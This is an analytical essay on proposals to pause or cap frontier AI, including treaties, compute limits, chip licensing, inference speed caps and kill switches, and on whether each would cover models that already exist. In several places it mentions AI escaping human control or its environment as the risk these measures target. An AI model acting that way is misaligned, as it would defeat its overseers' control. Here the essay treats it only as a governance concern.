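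Unlike Miotti, Stop AI proposes a transition for existing systems above the lower cap. It would phase them out slowly to avoid the collapse of infrastructure that depends on them. It then weakens this proposal by arguing that a fast phase-out is better than a slow one, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". It gives no timetable and does not explain how governments would find copies that people have already downloaded, but it also calls for a ban on the open-source spread of large models, which would make new copies harder to get.

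### Yudkowsky's shutdown is about training

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for much harsher enforcement than Miotti's treaty but did not ask anyone to delete a model. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on "new large training runs", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have considered an exception for AI trained solely on biology problems, but was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. He also wanted states to track every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips used for most AI work) and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement.

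Yudkowsky also demands the shutdown of "all the large GPU clusters". Companies use large clusters to serve models as well as to train them, so GPT-4's millions of users would probably have lost access, or at least had to share much less hardware. But he describes the clusters as where the most powerful AIs are "refined", which suggests that he was thinking of training. Even with the clusters shut down, OpenAI could have kept GPT-4's weights, and anyone with a downloaded model and a few chips could have kept running that model.

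Yudkowsky and Miotti both want the compute limit to fall as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky's limit applies to the computing power used in training, so lowering it would restrict only later training runs. Under Miotti's treaty, lowering the limit would make it illegal to keep models above the new limit, even if they had been lawfully trained and held until then.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have since published a book on the same subject, and its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The purpose stated in the draft's preamble is to prevent "the creation and deployment of artificial superintelligence", a goal that also concerns future systems.

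## Do pause proposals and conditional treaties reach existing models?

People who call for a pause on AI usually want to stop the next generation of models and leave the current one in use. Their proposals mostly forbid training or "development", and few mention finished models. The proposal from the campaign group PauseAI goes furthest because it also includes a rule on deployment. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let companies keep training until government testers judge the risk unacceptable, but it has no specific rule for a finished model that fails their tests.

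### The 2023 letter left models on the market alone

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which now has more than 31,000 signatories, appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

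This clearly covers only one of the six acts, training new models. In March 2023 that left no obvious gap, because no company had released a model more powerful than GPT-4. Today the same wording would leave dozens of more powerful models in use.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute made the exemption explicit. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff, speaking for themselves and not the signatories, wrote that they were not asking for a ban on using systems "already placed in the market". That description doesn't cover a model that a company had finished but not yet released. The letter would not have stopped its release, though, because the pause applied to training. The staff also mentioned that the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models, which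 would have covered this case.

The letter is less clear about post-training. The signatories wanted developers to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, safe and trustworthy. Much of that work is post-training, so the signatories can hardly have wanted to ban it altogether. But post-training could also make GPT-4 much better at mathematics, for example, which would arguably produce a system more powerful than GPT-4. The FAQ suggests a way to resolve this, which is to apply the pause to training runs above some compute threshold. A developer could then post-train an old model as long as each run stayed below the threshold.

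The signatories mention copies of weights only when they ask policymakers and developers to work on systems to "track model leaks". Such systems would help find stolen weights, but nobody would be obliged to delete them. The institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so it would not affect existing models unless one turned out to be superintelligent.

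### PauseAI's rule on deployment

PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty among all UN members, with an international agency to approve both deployments and large training runs. The version dated 9 October 2024 would let developers train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (weights), if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developer can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

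The proposal also allows deployment only "after no dangerous capabilities are present". This condition applies to models of any size, and PauseAI does not limit it to new ones. Whether it covers existing models depends on what deployment means. If deployment continues for as long as a company offers a model, OpenAI would have to submit GPT-4 for testing when the treaty took effect, and withdraw it if it failed. If deployment means only the initial release, the condition would not cover GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

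PauseAI (2025), the version dated 4 February 2025, supports the second reading because it adds the words "Pre-deployment evaluation" to the rule. Nobody can evaluate a model before deployment if it has already been on sale for two years. But a cloud company that began hosting Llama 3.1-405B after the treaty took effect would arguably be deploying it for the first time, and might need the agency's approval, while a competitor that already hosted the same file would not.

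PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change over time, but its proposal has no procedure for retesting approved models when it does. The proposal also does not restrict holding model weights. Publishing them would presumably count as deployment, though a private sale to one buyer might not.

PauseAI's proposal to require approval for training runs could affect existing models more than PauseAI intended. The agency would have to approve "new training runs" of models above a certain size, and the proposal suggests one billion parameters. Because this threshold depends on the model's size rather than the amount of training, and fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, any fine-tuning of Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion, could require approval. A student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters could also need approval.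 PauseAI may have meant only a model's first training run, but its wording does not exclude later ones.

The 2025 version also changed the capability limit from a comparison with GPT-4 to an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored roughly that. DeepSeek reported 88.5% for V3, which puts the 671-billion-parameter model above PauseAI's capability limit, though it is below the limits on size and compute. For existing models, a test like this has a practical advantage over a compute limit, because an inspector who has the weights can run it even if the developer has lost the training records.

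PauseAI's *Theory of Change* sums up the group's proposal as a global halt to "frontier AI development". Development is broader than training and could include all post-training, but it would be a stretch to apply the term to a company that only keeps selling a finished model.

### Better results without more training

A pause on training can also fail to prevent improvements that do not change a model's weights. In a comment on an online forum, Tan objected that PauseAI's strategy dates from a time when progress came mainly from larger training runs. Developers increasingly get better results by using more compute at inference, which they can do with an existing model. For instance, they can have it work through a problem at length or attempt it many times.

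Tan also believed that progress from training had slowed so much that AI development had in a sense already paused. That claim now looks weak, since companies have since trained much larger models, including Grok-3, but the point about inference doesn't depend on it. If a company can make an old model more useful just by running it for longer, a ban on training doesn't freeze the abilities of existing models, even if everyone obeys it.

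PauseAI had partly anticipated this. Both versions of its proposal warn that some "runtime innovations" could drastically change what people can do with existing models, and suggest limiting the publication of such methods. That limit would slow the spread of new techniques without restricting who may run a model. It would be hard to enforce, because a prompting method can be as short as a paragraph.

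### The Pause Button and chips that count

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works with PauseAI, propose enforcing a pause mainly through hardware. Their white paper has no rule for existing models, but some of its mechanisms would affect them, because a chip that limits computation may restrict running an old model as well as training a new one.

Under offline licensing, the clearest example, each chip would have a budget of operations, and once it had used them up, its owner would need a new licence from a regulator or treaty body. As a rule of thumb, running a standard language model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so Llama 3.1-405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. A group of chips with a combined budget of 10^21 operations could produce about 1.2 billion tokens before stopping. If the authority then refused to renew the licence, the owner could keep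 Llama's weights but not run the model on those chips.

The white paper presents licensing as a way to stop AI development. An authority could renew licences automatically for companies that only run models, but it would need a way to check what they were doing. The authors think chipmakers could add offline licensing to existing chips within about a year by updating the chips' firmware (the built-in software that controls them). They rate this version as easy to introduce but weak against tampering.

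A more ambitious mechanism is a tamper-proof cap on FLOP. Secure processors would attach a "receipt" to each result of a computation, so that an inspector could add up all the operations used to train a model since its random initialization. Existing models have no such receipts, and the white paper does not explain how a secure chip should treat their weights. If the chip counted their past training as zero, anyone could add a full allowance of post-training to a model already above the limit. If it rejected weights without receipts, no existing model could run on the new hardware. The parties could also assign each existing model an official total, but they would first have to agree on the totals.

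Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe "model locking", which does restrict deployment and transfer. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and an oversight body would hold the key. The developer could train and test the model, but would need the body's approval to release or transfer it. They acknowledge in the white paper that the developer could still misuse the model internally. Model locking would not restrict DeepSeek-V3, because its unencrypted weights are already public. If somebody post-trained V3 on locking chips, the new version would presumably be encrypted, but the original would remain available to everyone.

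### A treaty that depends on a warning

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in Time magazine in November 2024, would not pause anything at first. It draws on a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for "if-then commitments", which are promises to act if tests find that an AI system has a specified dangerous capability. Under the 2024 version, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when that point had come.

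The proposal described all AI at the time, November 2024, as far below the level at which people could lose control of it, and therefore unaffected. This was a judgement about the AI of the time, not a legal exemption, so it doesn't settle what should happen to a later model that does come close to that level. For future general models, the proposal suggested that developers might have to show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, a figure taken from nuclear safety. They wouldn't have to show this for models already in use.

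*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the fuller version from March 2025, recommends a compute threshold above which developers would have to accept audits. The safety institutes would set the threshold, and the paper does not suggest a number. The institutes would test models above it for dangerous capabilities, with access to the models' inner workings as well as their answers. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that "its development is paused".

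This differs from the 2024 version in two relevant ways. The later halt applies to development of the model that failed rather than to unsafe training in general, so a competitor with a similar model could apparently carry on until its own audit. The grounds for a pause now include malicious use as well as loss of control, and a model can be open to malicious use long after its developer has stopped working on it.

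### What "development" covers

Scholefield and colleagues do not define "development". Elsewhere they mention evaluations that determine whether a model may be "further developed or deployed", which suggests that they regard development and deployment as separate steps. On that reading, a pause would stop the developer's own post-training, but not the sale or use of the finished model. The treaty has no provision for withdrawing a model from the market.

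The audits might cover more than the pause does. The paper would require them "for models above the threshold", which, read literally, includes GPT-4 and any other existing model trained with enough compute. Developers of such models would also have to accept audits of their information security and management, even if they had stopped training new ones. But the paper specifies that evaluations should take place during development, so a company could argue that a finished model is exempt from evaluation.

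The authors also leave the institutes to decide how to count compute. They note a disagreement over whether a threshold should include only the compute for the first large training run, or also post-training and inference. The choice could determine whether an existing model is covered. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is below a hypothetical threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but counting post-training and inference could put it above.

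- If only the first training run counts, Qwen stays below the threshold permanently.
- If post-training counts too, Qwen crosses it after another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training.
- If all inference counts as well, Qwen could cross the threshold without any further training. With 72 billion weights, it would do so after its users had generated nearly 15 trillion tokens.

Nobody could calculate the last total for an open-weight model such as Qwen, since most of its users don't report their usage to anyone. The institutes could instead count the compute a model uses on a single task, which would be closer to Tan's concern about models that improve when they run for longer. The paper does not discuss these options.

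### The model that fails its audit

The conditional design is hardest to apply to the model that leads to a pause. An institute has to test a model to find out that it is dangerous, so by then the developer has at least a partly trained version. The table separates what the 2025 text requires from what seems to remain lawful because the text does not mention it, so the last column is an inference.

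| The model when the institute finds an unacceptable risk | What the state must do | What apparently remains lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Partly trained | Make the developer stop training it | Keeping the saved weights and running them internally |
| Finished but unreleased | Stop any further development | Internal use, sale of the weights and possibly release |
| On sale through its developer's servers | Stop any further development | Continuing to sell access |
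| Published as open weights | Stop any further development | Downloading, hosting and running copies |

For an open-weight model, it is also unclear whose development work the state must pause. If the duty covers only the original developer, anyone else can keep fine-tuning the model. If it covers everyone, each state would have to stop any number of people from working on files they already have. The paper has no rule on copies that would help choose between these readings.

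A requirement to pause development of a model that fails its audit does not clearly forbid the model's release. A government would probably use other powers to prevent the release, and might argue that the treaty's purpose required it to. But another government could read the same text as permitting release and let its own companies proceed.

The gap would matter less if the audits worked as intended. Institutes would test models at intervals during training, so they would usually find a dangerous one before its release, while the only copies were still on the developer's computers. The required security audits would then help prevent theft. The paper includes no duty to delete a paused model's weights, so the authors seem to assume that developers would keep them.

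But this does not help with models that developers finished before the treaty took effect, and audits can miss dangerous abilities because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, changing the prompts can greatly affect a model's results. A model might pass its last audit, go on sale, and turn out a year later to have a dangerous ability that the testers did not find. The treaty's provisions do not require anyone to test it again. As groundwork for the treaty, the paper recommends that companies report harm caused by AI. Such reports could reveal the problem, but the recommendation includes no consequence for the model involved.

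Stronger evidence may also come later. The paper discusses researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that tests should be convincing enough to persuade policymakers and the public to act. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI can help non-experts create biological weapons. Such a trial would take time and need a fairly capable model, quite possibly one already on the market. Governments that waited for this kind of evidence would be more likely to need the power to withdraw models, which the treaty does not give them.

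### Calls to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

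This request restricts none of the six acts. The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down, but they propose no limit and no date for doing so. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the authors were taking the regulatory climate into account. Notebookcheck read the request as a call for a verifiable brake that governments could use if necessary.

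The letter's phrase "automated AI development" could still matter for existing models. It refers to AI systems that do the work of AI researchers, and a company automates this work by running models it already has. To slow it down, governments might need to limit or at least monitor how much companies run existing models for research, as well as limiting new training runs. This is an inference from the letter's subject, since its request doesn't mention any such measure.

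Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It calls for slower progress at the frontier and is not a draft treaty with terms that could be applied to older models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also spoken of pacing development after an incident in July led the company to pause its own training.

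Governments have shown that they can take a released model out of use without a pause treaty. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, before access was restored. A pause treaty could easily include a similar power for closed models.

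## Would proposed agencies, licences and running limits cover existing models?

Some proposals would set up a permanent international body to control advanced AI, and most would give it power over who may build new large models. Even a monopoly on new development would not necessarily give the body custody of existing models, meaning control over who may keep and run them. Limits on how fast a model may run would cover existing models, because they apply whenever somebody uses a model, regardless of when its developer trained it.

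### A monopoly on training

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a highly secure research facility that its member states would fund and govern together. It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a compute limit, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs by anyone else and would restrict AI chip exports to non-member countries.

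Under this plan, OpenAI could not train a successor to GPT-4. But the paper has no rule on who keeps GPT-4's weights, and the moratorium applies to training runs, so OpenAI could apparently continue to run the model and sell access to it. OpenAI could probably also continue post-training the model, as long as each run stayed below the limit.

Hausenloy and colleagues, however, want MAGIC to have a monopoly on development, with "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else", which could mean that nobody outside MAGIC may have a large model at all. But in nuclear policy, non-proliferation usually means preventing weapons from spreading to new owners, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep theirs. On that reading, OpenAI could keep GPT-4 but could not sell the weights to another company.

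The narrower reading fits the rest of the paper better. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that MAGIC's own research could be dangerous if it spread. For example, its scientists might find ways to get the same abilities out of smaller models, and outsiders could then use those methods to make the largest available models much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers in member states. This danger would be much smaller if everyone outside MAGIC had given up their large models.

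They also cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Under that treaty, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It restricts making and trading CFCs but does not require anyone to throw away a refrigerator that already contains them.

MAGIC's research would begin with experiments on the largest current models, at about the level of GPT-4. Private companies owned these in 2023, and the paper does not specify whether MAGIC would buy a copy of the weights, persuade member states to demand one, or train a similar model itself. OpenAI would keep its original model even if it gave MAGIC a copy.

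MAGIC would lower its limit as algorithms improve. The limit applies to training runs, so lowering it would bring more future runs under the monopoly without affecting finished models. A reduction under Miotti's compute-cap treaty would affect finished models.

### A switch for emergencies

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) makes MAGIC part of a wider plan, originally written with Akash Wasil. Only MAGIC could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. In a regulated tier below that, companies would have to give a regulator positive evidence that a model was safe. MAGIC would leave the bottom tier alone. These rules all apply to development. Companies would also have to prove that a critical system was safe before releasing it to the public, but a model already on sale is past that point.

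The plan does cover existing models in an emergency. Governments would build what Miotti calls a "kill switch", a set of procedures for detecting a danger, alerting the right people, and halting a training run or withdrawing a released model. Officials would tell the developer, or the company whose computers the model runs on, to cut off access. Like the emergency plans in Miotti's treaty, this would not affect copies on private machines.

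Governments would hold a drill every few months. In Miotti's example, officials pretend that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT users carry out very dangerous cyberattacks, and they work with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

This example suggests that ChatGPT would still be on sale after a country had introduced its own compute cap, the plan's first step. But GPT-4, then available to paying ChatGPT users, was about twenty times over the cap. The third step is an international treaty, and Miotti cites his own draft as an example. That draft bans possessing or using models above the same limit. Governments that followed the whole plan would therefore spend about a year practising shutdowns of ChatGPT lasting a few minutes, and then have to shut down its larger models permanently.

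Miotti's criticism of voluntary safety policies is a good reason for an emergency power over released models. He objects that these policies depend on tests for dangerous abilities, when people regularly discover what a model can do long after its release to millions of users.

Miotti lists the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another 2023 proposal, as related work, and Scholefield and colleagues also cite it. Its text no longer seems readily available, so it is unclear whether its rules covered existing models.

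### Certifying countries

An international agency could also leave the regulation of models and companies to national governments, and check whether those governments do it properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, compares this body to the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping.

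Under *International Governance of Civilian AI*, states could press other countries to comply by banning imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. If a manufacturer in an uncertified country used Llama to design engine parts, it could lose its foreign customers, even if Meta had trained Llama years earlier.

In a certified country, the standards the organisation adopted would determine who may hold and run an existing model. These standards might resemble those in aviation. An airline needs a valid certificate of airworthiness for an old aircraft as well as a new one, and regulators can ground a type already in service, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Similar AI standards would require existing models to meet current rules to stay in use. But the organisation could instead adopt standards that applied only to new training runs. In either case,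 a defence ministry's copy of a model would be outside the scheme, because Trager and colleagues are concerned with civilian AI.

### Controlling chips instead of weights

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to monitor how well countries regulate frontier AI (the largest and most advanced models). Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield calls this import rule a Secure Chips Agreement, or a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for AI, but it would control chips, not the spread of model weights.

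The national rules that the agency would check are mainly for new models. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, and might later need its approval. Regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model, which Belfield calls "release gate regulation". This would presumably not apply to models already on the market when it took effect.

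Older models would also tend to drop out of Belfield's system over time. His threshold for extra scrutiny is 10^26 FLOP, and he expects it to rise so that it only ever affects a small number of frontier models. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the threshold today but would be below it if regulators raised the threshold to 10^27. In the compute-cap treaties, the limits are expected to fall instead. Belfield's approach makes sense if the main danger comes from the newest and largest models, but it offers little protection if people learn to do more with an old one.

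Chips still give governments some influence over existing models. Belfield points out that companies need advanced chips to run models on a large scale as well as to train frontier models. Suppose a country loses its certification after its companies have downloaded DeepSeek-V3. The country would keep the weights and chips it already has. Nine H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, are enough to hold the model, so a ministry or a university could go on using it. A company that wanted to offer V3 to the whole population would need thousands of chips and could not import any more of the best ones.

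Belfield also considers a joint project in which the US, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. A later stage is to "fold in remaining projects". If a company's whole AI programme joined, its existing models might come under shared custody too, which would go further than MAGIC's monopoly on training.

### Limits on running speed

A limit in FLOP/s can apply to inference as well as training, in which case it covers models regardless of when they were trained. In the first version of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) called for hard limits on the computation used both to train and to run neural networks.

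The 2025 version of that essay and *A Narrow Path* both set speed limits as well as the training limits described earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling and a lower licensing level for each proposal. The table converts these speeds into the equivalent number of H100 chips, at 990 trillion FLOP/s each, and into tokens per second from one existing model, Llama 3.1-405B. Llama uses about 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token, so the last column is the speed divided by that number.

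| Speed | Rule | H100 chips | Llama's maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence, *A Narrow Path* | About 100 | 120,000 tokens a second |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Licence, *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,010 | 1.2 million tokens a second |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Ceiling, *A Narrow Path* | About 10,100 | 12 million tokens a second |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Ceiling, *Keep the Future Human* | About 101,000 | 120 million tokens a second |

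These outputs assume that every chip works at its full rated speed, which never happens in practice. The number of chips that fit under each limit also depends on how regulators count operations. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so the number would halve if they counted 8-bit operations at full value.

### Whose speed counts?

A ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s could apply to a data centre, to a cluster (connected chips that work together) or to one AI system wherever it runs. The effect on existing models would be quite different in each case.

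Aguirre's ceiling applies to running AI systems, not to buildings or chip ownership. He wants the jurisdictions that host these systems to limit "the compute rate of AI model outputs". A company could have 200,000 H100s in one place without breaking the rule, provided that no AI system running on them exceeded the limit.

For *A Narrow Path*, Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^19 only as a strict limit on processing speed and do not say what it applies to. The numbers would fit a cluster limit meant to slow down illegal training, but this is only an inference. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice it. At Aguirre's ceiling, the same run would take about four months.

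If the ceiling applies to clusters or data centres, it restricts existing models very little. An operator with 30,000 H100s could divide them among three or more sites, run a copy of Llama at each, and serve the same customers as before. Splitting a single training run this way would be harder because its chips have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas copies of a finished model can answer different users without communicating.

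Each of these sites would still be large. Koopmanschap and Barten say 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts of power, and cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds use more than that. Many companies would have to break up their clusters, but they would not have to give up any models.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI oppose a ban on building new data centres in the United States, partly because it would not directly address the risks from AI. Such a ban would also leave companies free to run every existing model in the data centres they already have.

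### What a ceiling would mean for Llama

If the ceiling applies to one AI system and all copies run by the same company count together, a company limited to 10^19 FLOP/s could generate at most 12 million tokens a second with Llama, or about a trillion a day. If a typical answer is 500 tokens long, that is roughly two billion answers a day, or more than 400 million with chips running at a fifth of their rated speed. Only a handful of the world's largest AI services could come near this limit.

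Almost everyone else could carry on as before. A hospital might run a compressed copy of Llama on a server with eight H100s, whose combined speed of about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s is less than a thousandth of the lower ceiling. The hospital could keep the weights, copy them to a second server or give them to another hospital. A company that reached the ceiling could also keep all its copies of the weights, and would only have to run fewer at once.

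The definitions in *Keep the Future Human* suggest that the limit may be looser still. They count towards an output every computation that could have changed it. When Llama answers two unrelated users, the work on one answer doesn't affect the other, so there seems to be no reason to add the computation for both together. A single conversation at 50 tokens a second takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and Aguirre's ceiling is 2.5 million times higher. On this reading, even the largest chatbot service might be unaffected.

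The ceiling would then apply mainly to many copies working on the same task. If 2.5 million copies of Llama each wrote 50 tokens a second towards one result, such as the design of a new AI model, their computation would be counted together and would reach 10^20 FLOP/s. Large-scale cooperation is arguably a better target than ordinary use, since a huge group of copies working together can do things that no single copy can. But regulators would have to know which copies were cooperating, and they could not learn this from the number of chips a company runs.

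A speed limit does little to stop people from improving an existing model. The post-training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 10^24 FLOP, by the estimates given earlier. That would take about 28 hours at 10^19 FLOP/s and less than three hours at 10^20. Preventing such improvements would require a separate limit on post-training.

### A limit on the total behind each output

Aguirre also proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on "the total compute going into any AI model output". Koopmanschap and Barten list this with the training limits in other proposals, but it goes further for existing models because the total includes the computation used to train them. If a company used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for training, every output would exceed the limit. The company could keep the model file but could not lawfully run the model in any jurisdiction that applied the rule, even if it had finished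 training years earlier.

This would effectively ban the use of existing models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, although it does not mention them. It would have affected no known model in mid-2025, but if training runs have kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimated, it could affect real products by the time anyone adopted it.

Regulators could adjust the limit. If they lowered it to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, any further output from Grok-3 would be unlawful, but DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B would still be far below the limit.

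Aguirre's Keep the Future Human might not apply the limit to existing models at first. The example implementation in its appendix begins with a pause on new training runs above 10^27 FLOP. During that stage, a company could keep running a model it had already trained above that threshold.

Because the count is recursive, the limit can also apply to a small model trained on the output of larger ones. Suppose a developer trains a small model on text from Grok-3 and from another model that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Each of the larger models is below the limit, but their combined training compute is 1.06 × 10^27 FLOP, which puts the small model above it.

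This rule is difficult to apply to an existing model, because its developer may not know which of its training documents came from an AI. Web text has included a lot of AI writing since 2023. Aguirre wants regulators to count a computation unless there is a clear reason to believe that it could not have affected the output. If regulators took this literally, a few thousand ChatGPT answers in a large collection of web pages would add all of GPT-4's training compute to the total for a model trained on those pages. Regulators would probably need to ignore such small traces to make the rule workable.

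### Licences for models already in use

Licensing would affect existing models mainly by requiring permission to run or change them, since a licence to train can do little about a model that has already been trained.

The survey by Koopmanschap and Barten treats 10^18 FLOP/s in *Keep the Future Human* as a licensing level, but the essay's section on compute accounting proposes only a duty to report at that level. Countries that host large-scale training would require reports on the compute used for "training and operating all models" above either 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. "All" includes existing models, and "operating" includes running them. Llama was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so even the hospital with one server might have to report its use, although the server runs far below 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre may have had only developers and large operators in mind.

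He also describes a way to enforce licences through hardware, similar to the offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Under what Keep the Future Human calls metered inference or training, a "governor", the authority that controls the licence, sets an allowance of time, operations or possibly tokens. If each allowance is small, the governor can soon turn the model off by not renewing the allowance. A governor could also impose a speed limit, for instance by letting the chips connect only to other chips on an approved list.

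These controls could work as well for an old model as for a new one, as long as it runs on hardware that has them. That is a serious limitation for Llama, because its weights are public and anyone with older chips could run it without a licence. Over the years, as people replaced worn-out chips with controlled ones, a growing share of the use of existing models would come under the licensing system. For a closed model such as GPT-4, the authority would only need the cooperation of the few companies that run it.

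*A Narrow Path* would apparently require a licence to run an existing model on more than about 100 H100s, if the level of 10^17 FLOP/s applies to inference. That is the scale of a mid-sized business or a large university department, so many more users would need permission than under Aguirre's figure. While they waited for a decision, they could keep the model and run it on fewer chips.

*A Narrow Path* also has an "Application License", which Koopmanschap and Barten describe as covering modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they use. The licence could apply to existing models from the first day. DeepSeek would have needed one to turn V3 into R1, and so would a student who found a way to make Llama much better at chemistry with little compute, but a developer who only changed Llama's tone would not. The EU's one-third test for modified models would not cover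 the student's work.

A developer often doesn't know whether a modification will make a model more capable until after making it, and would then already have the improved version. A regulator could require permission in advance for any modification that might increase capabilities, but that would cover a lot of harmless fine-tuning. It is also debatable whether giving an unchanged model software that lets it use a web browser or check its own work counts as modifying it.

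People who use an existing model as it is, on a small number of chips, would not need any of these licences, but they might still conflict with the aims of *A Narrow Path*. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists four conditions that its policies are meant to achieve: no AIs that improve AIs, none that can break out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on general intelligence to keep AI below superhuman level at general tasks. None depends on a model's training date. A company that uses an old model to write and test code for a new one could arguably break the first condition, even if the old model is well below every compute limit.

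According to starship006, the conditions would be fairly costly to meet and the necessary measures would probably be unpopular. Applying the first condition to existing models would add to the cost, because a regulator would have to distinguish work on AI from other software. It would also add to the unpopularity, because programmers use these models every day.

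## How does the 2025 MIRI draft treat models trained before it takes effect?

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, people could keep and run existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. It appears to be the only draft treaty with a separate compute limit for further training of existing models. Under *A Narrow Path*, a developer would need a licence to make an existing model more capable, however little compute that took.

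The draft would allow models to run on more than sixteen H100 chips only where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A company that had broken no rule could therefore become unable to use a model trained before the treaty took effect.

The United States and China would lead the coalition that carries out the agreement. The coalition's technical body would do the daily work, and an Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, could veto the body's decisions. The table shows how the articles apply to a model that already exists when the agreement takes effect.

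| Act | Rule for an existing model |
|---|---|
| Training it further | Free up to 10^22 FLOP; approval needed up to 10^23; forbidden above that |
| Holding the weights | No restriction |
| Running it | Free on up to 16 H100-equivalents; only in monitored facilities on more |
| Hosting it for others | The same as running it |
| Transferring or publishing the weights | No restriction |

The last row means xAI could apparently publish Grok-3's weights the day after the agreement took effect, and nobody could reverse the release. In an appendix on what governments could do before any agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest better protecting current AI projects against theft and working with China on standards for open-weight models, but the articles require neither.

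### Two limits on training

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 but within these limits need permission. The developer must report the run before it starts, hand over the code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains.

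Article II also counts any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. Otherwise, a company could resume an old model's first training run, call it pre-training and claim the higher limit.

Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the 10^23 limit is meant for older models, but Article II mentions these only as an example. Read literally, the limit covers new models too, so a company that trained one with 8 × 10^23 FLOP could add at most 10^23 in a later run. Unlike the owner of an old model, the company could avoid this limit by doing more of the work before it declared pre-training finished, because the draft's definition of pre-training includes reinforcement learning that takes place before the developer adapts the model to particular tasks.

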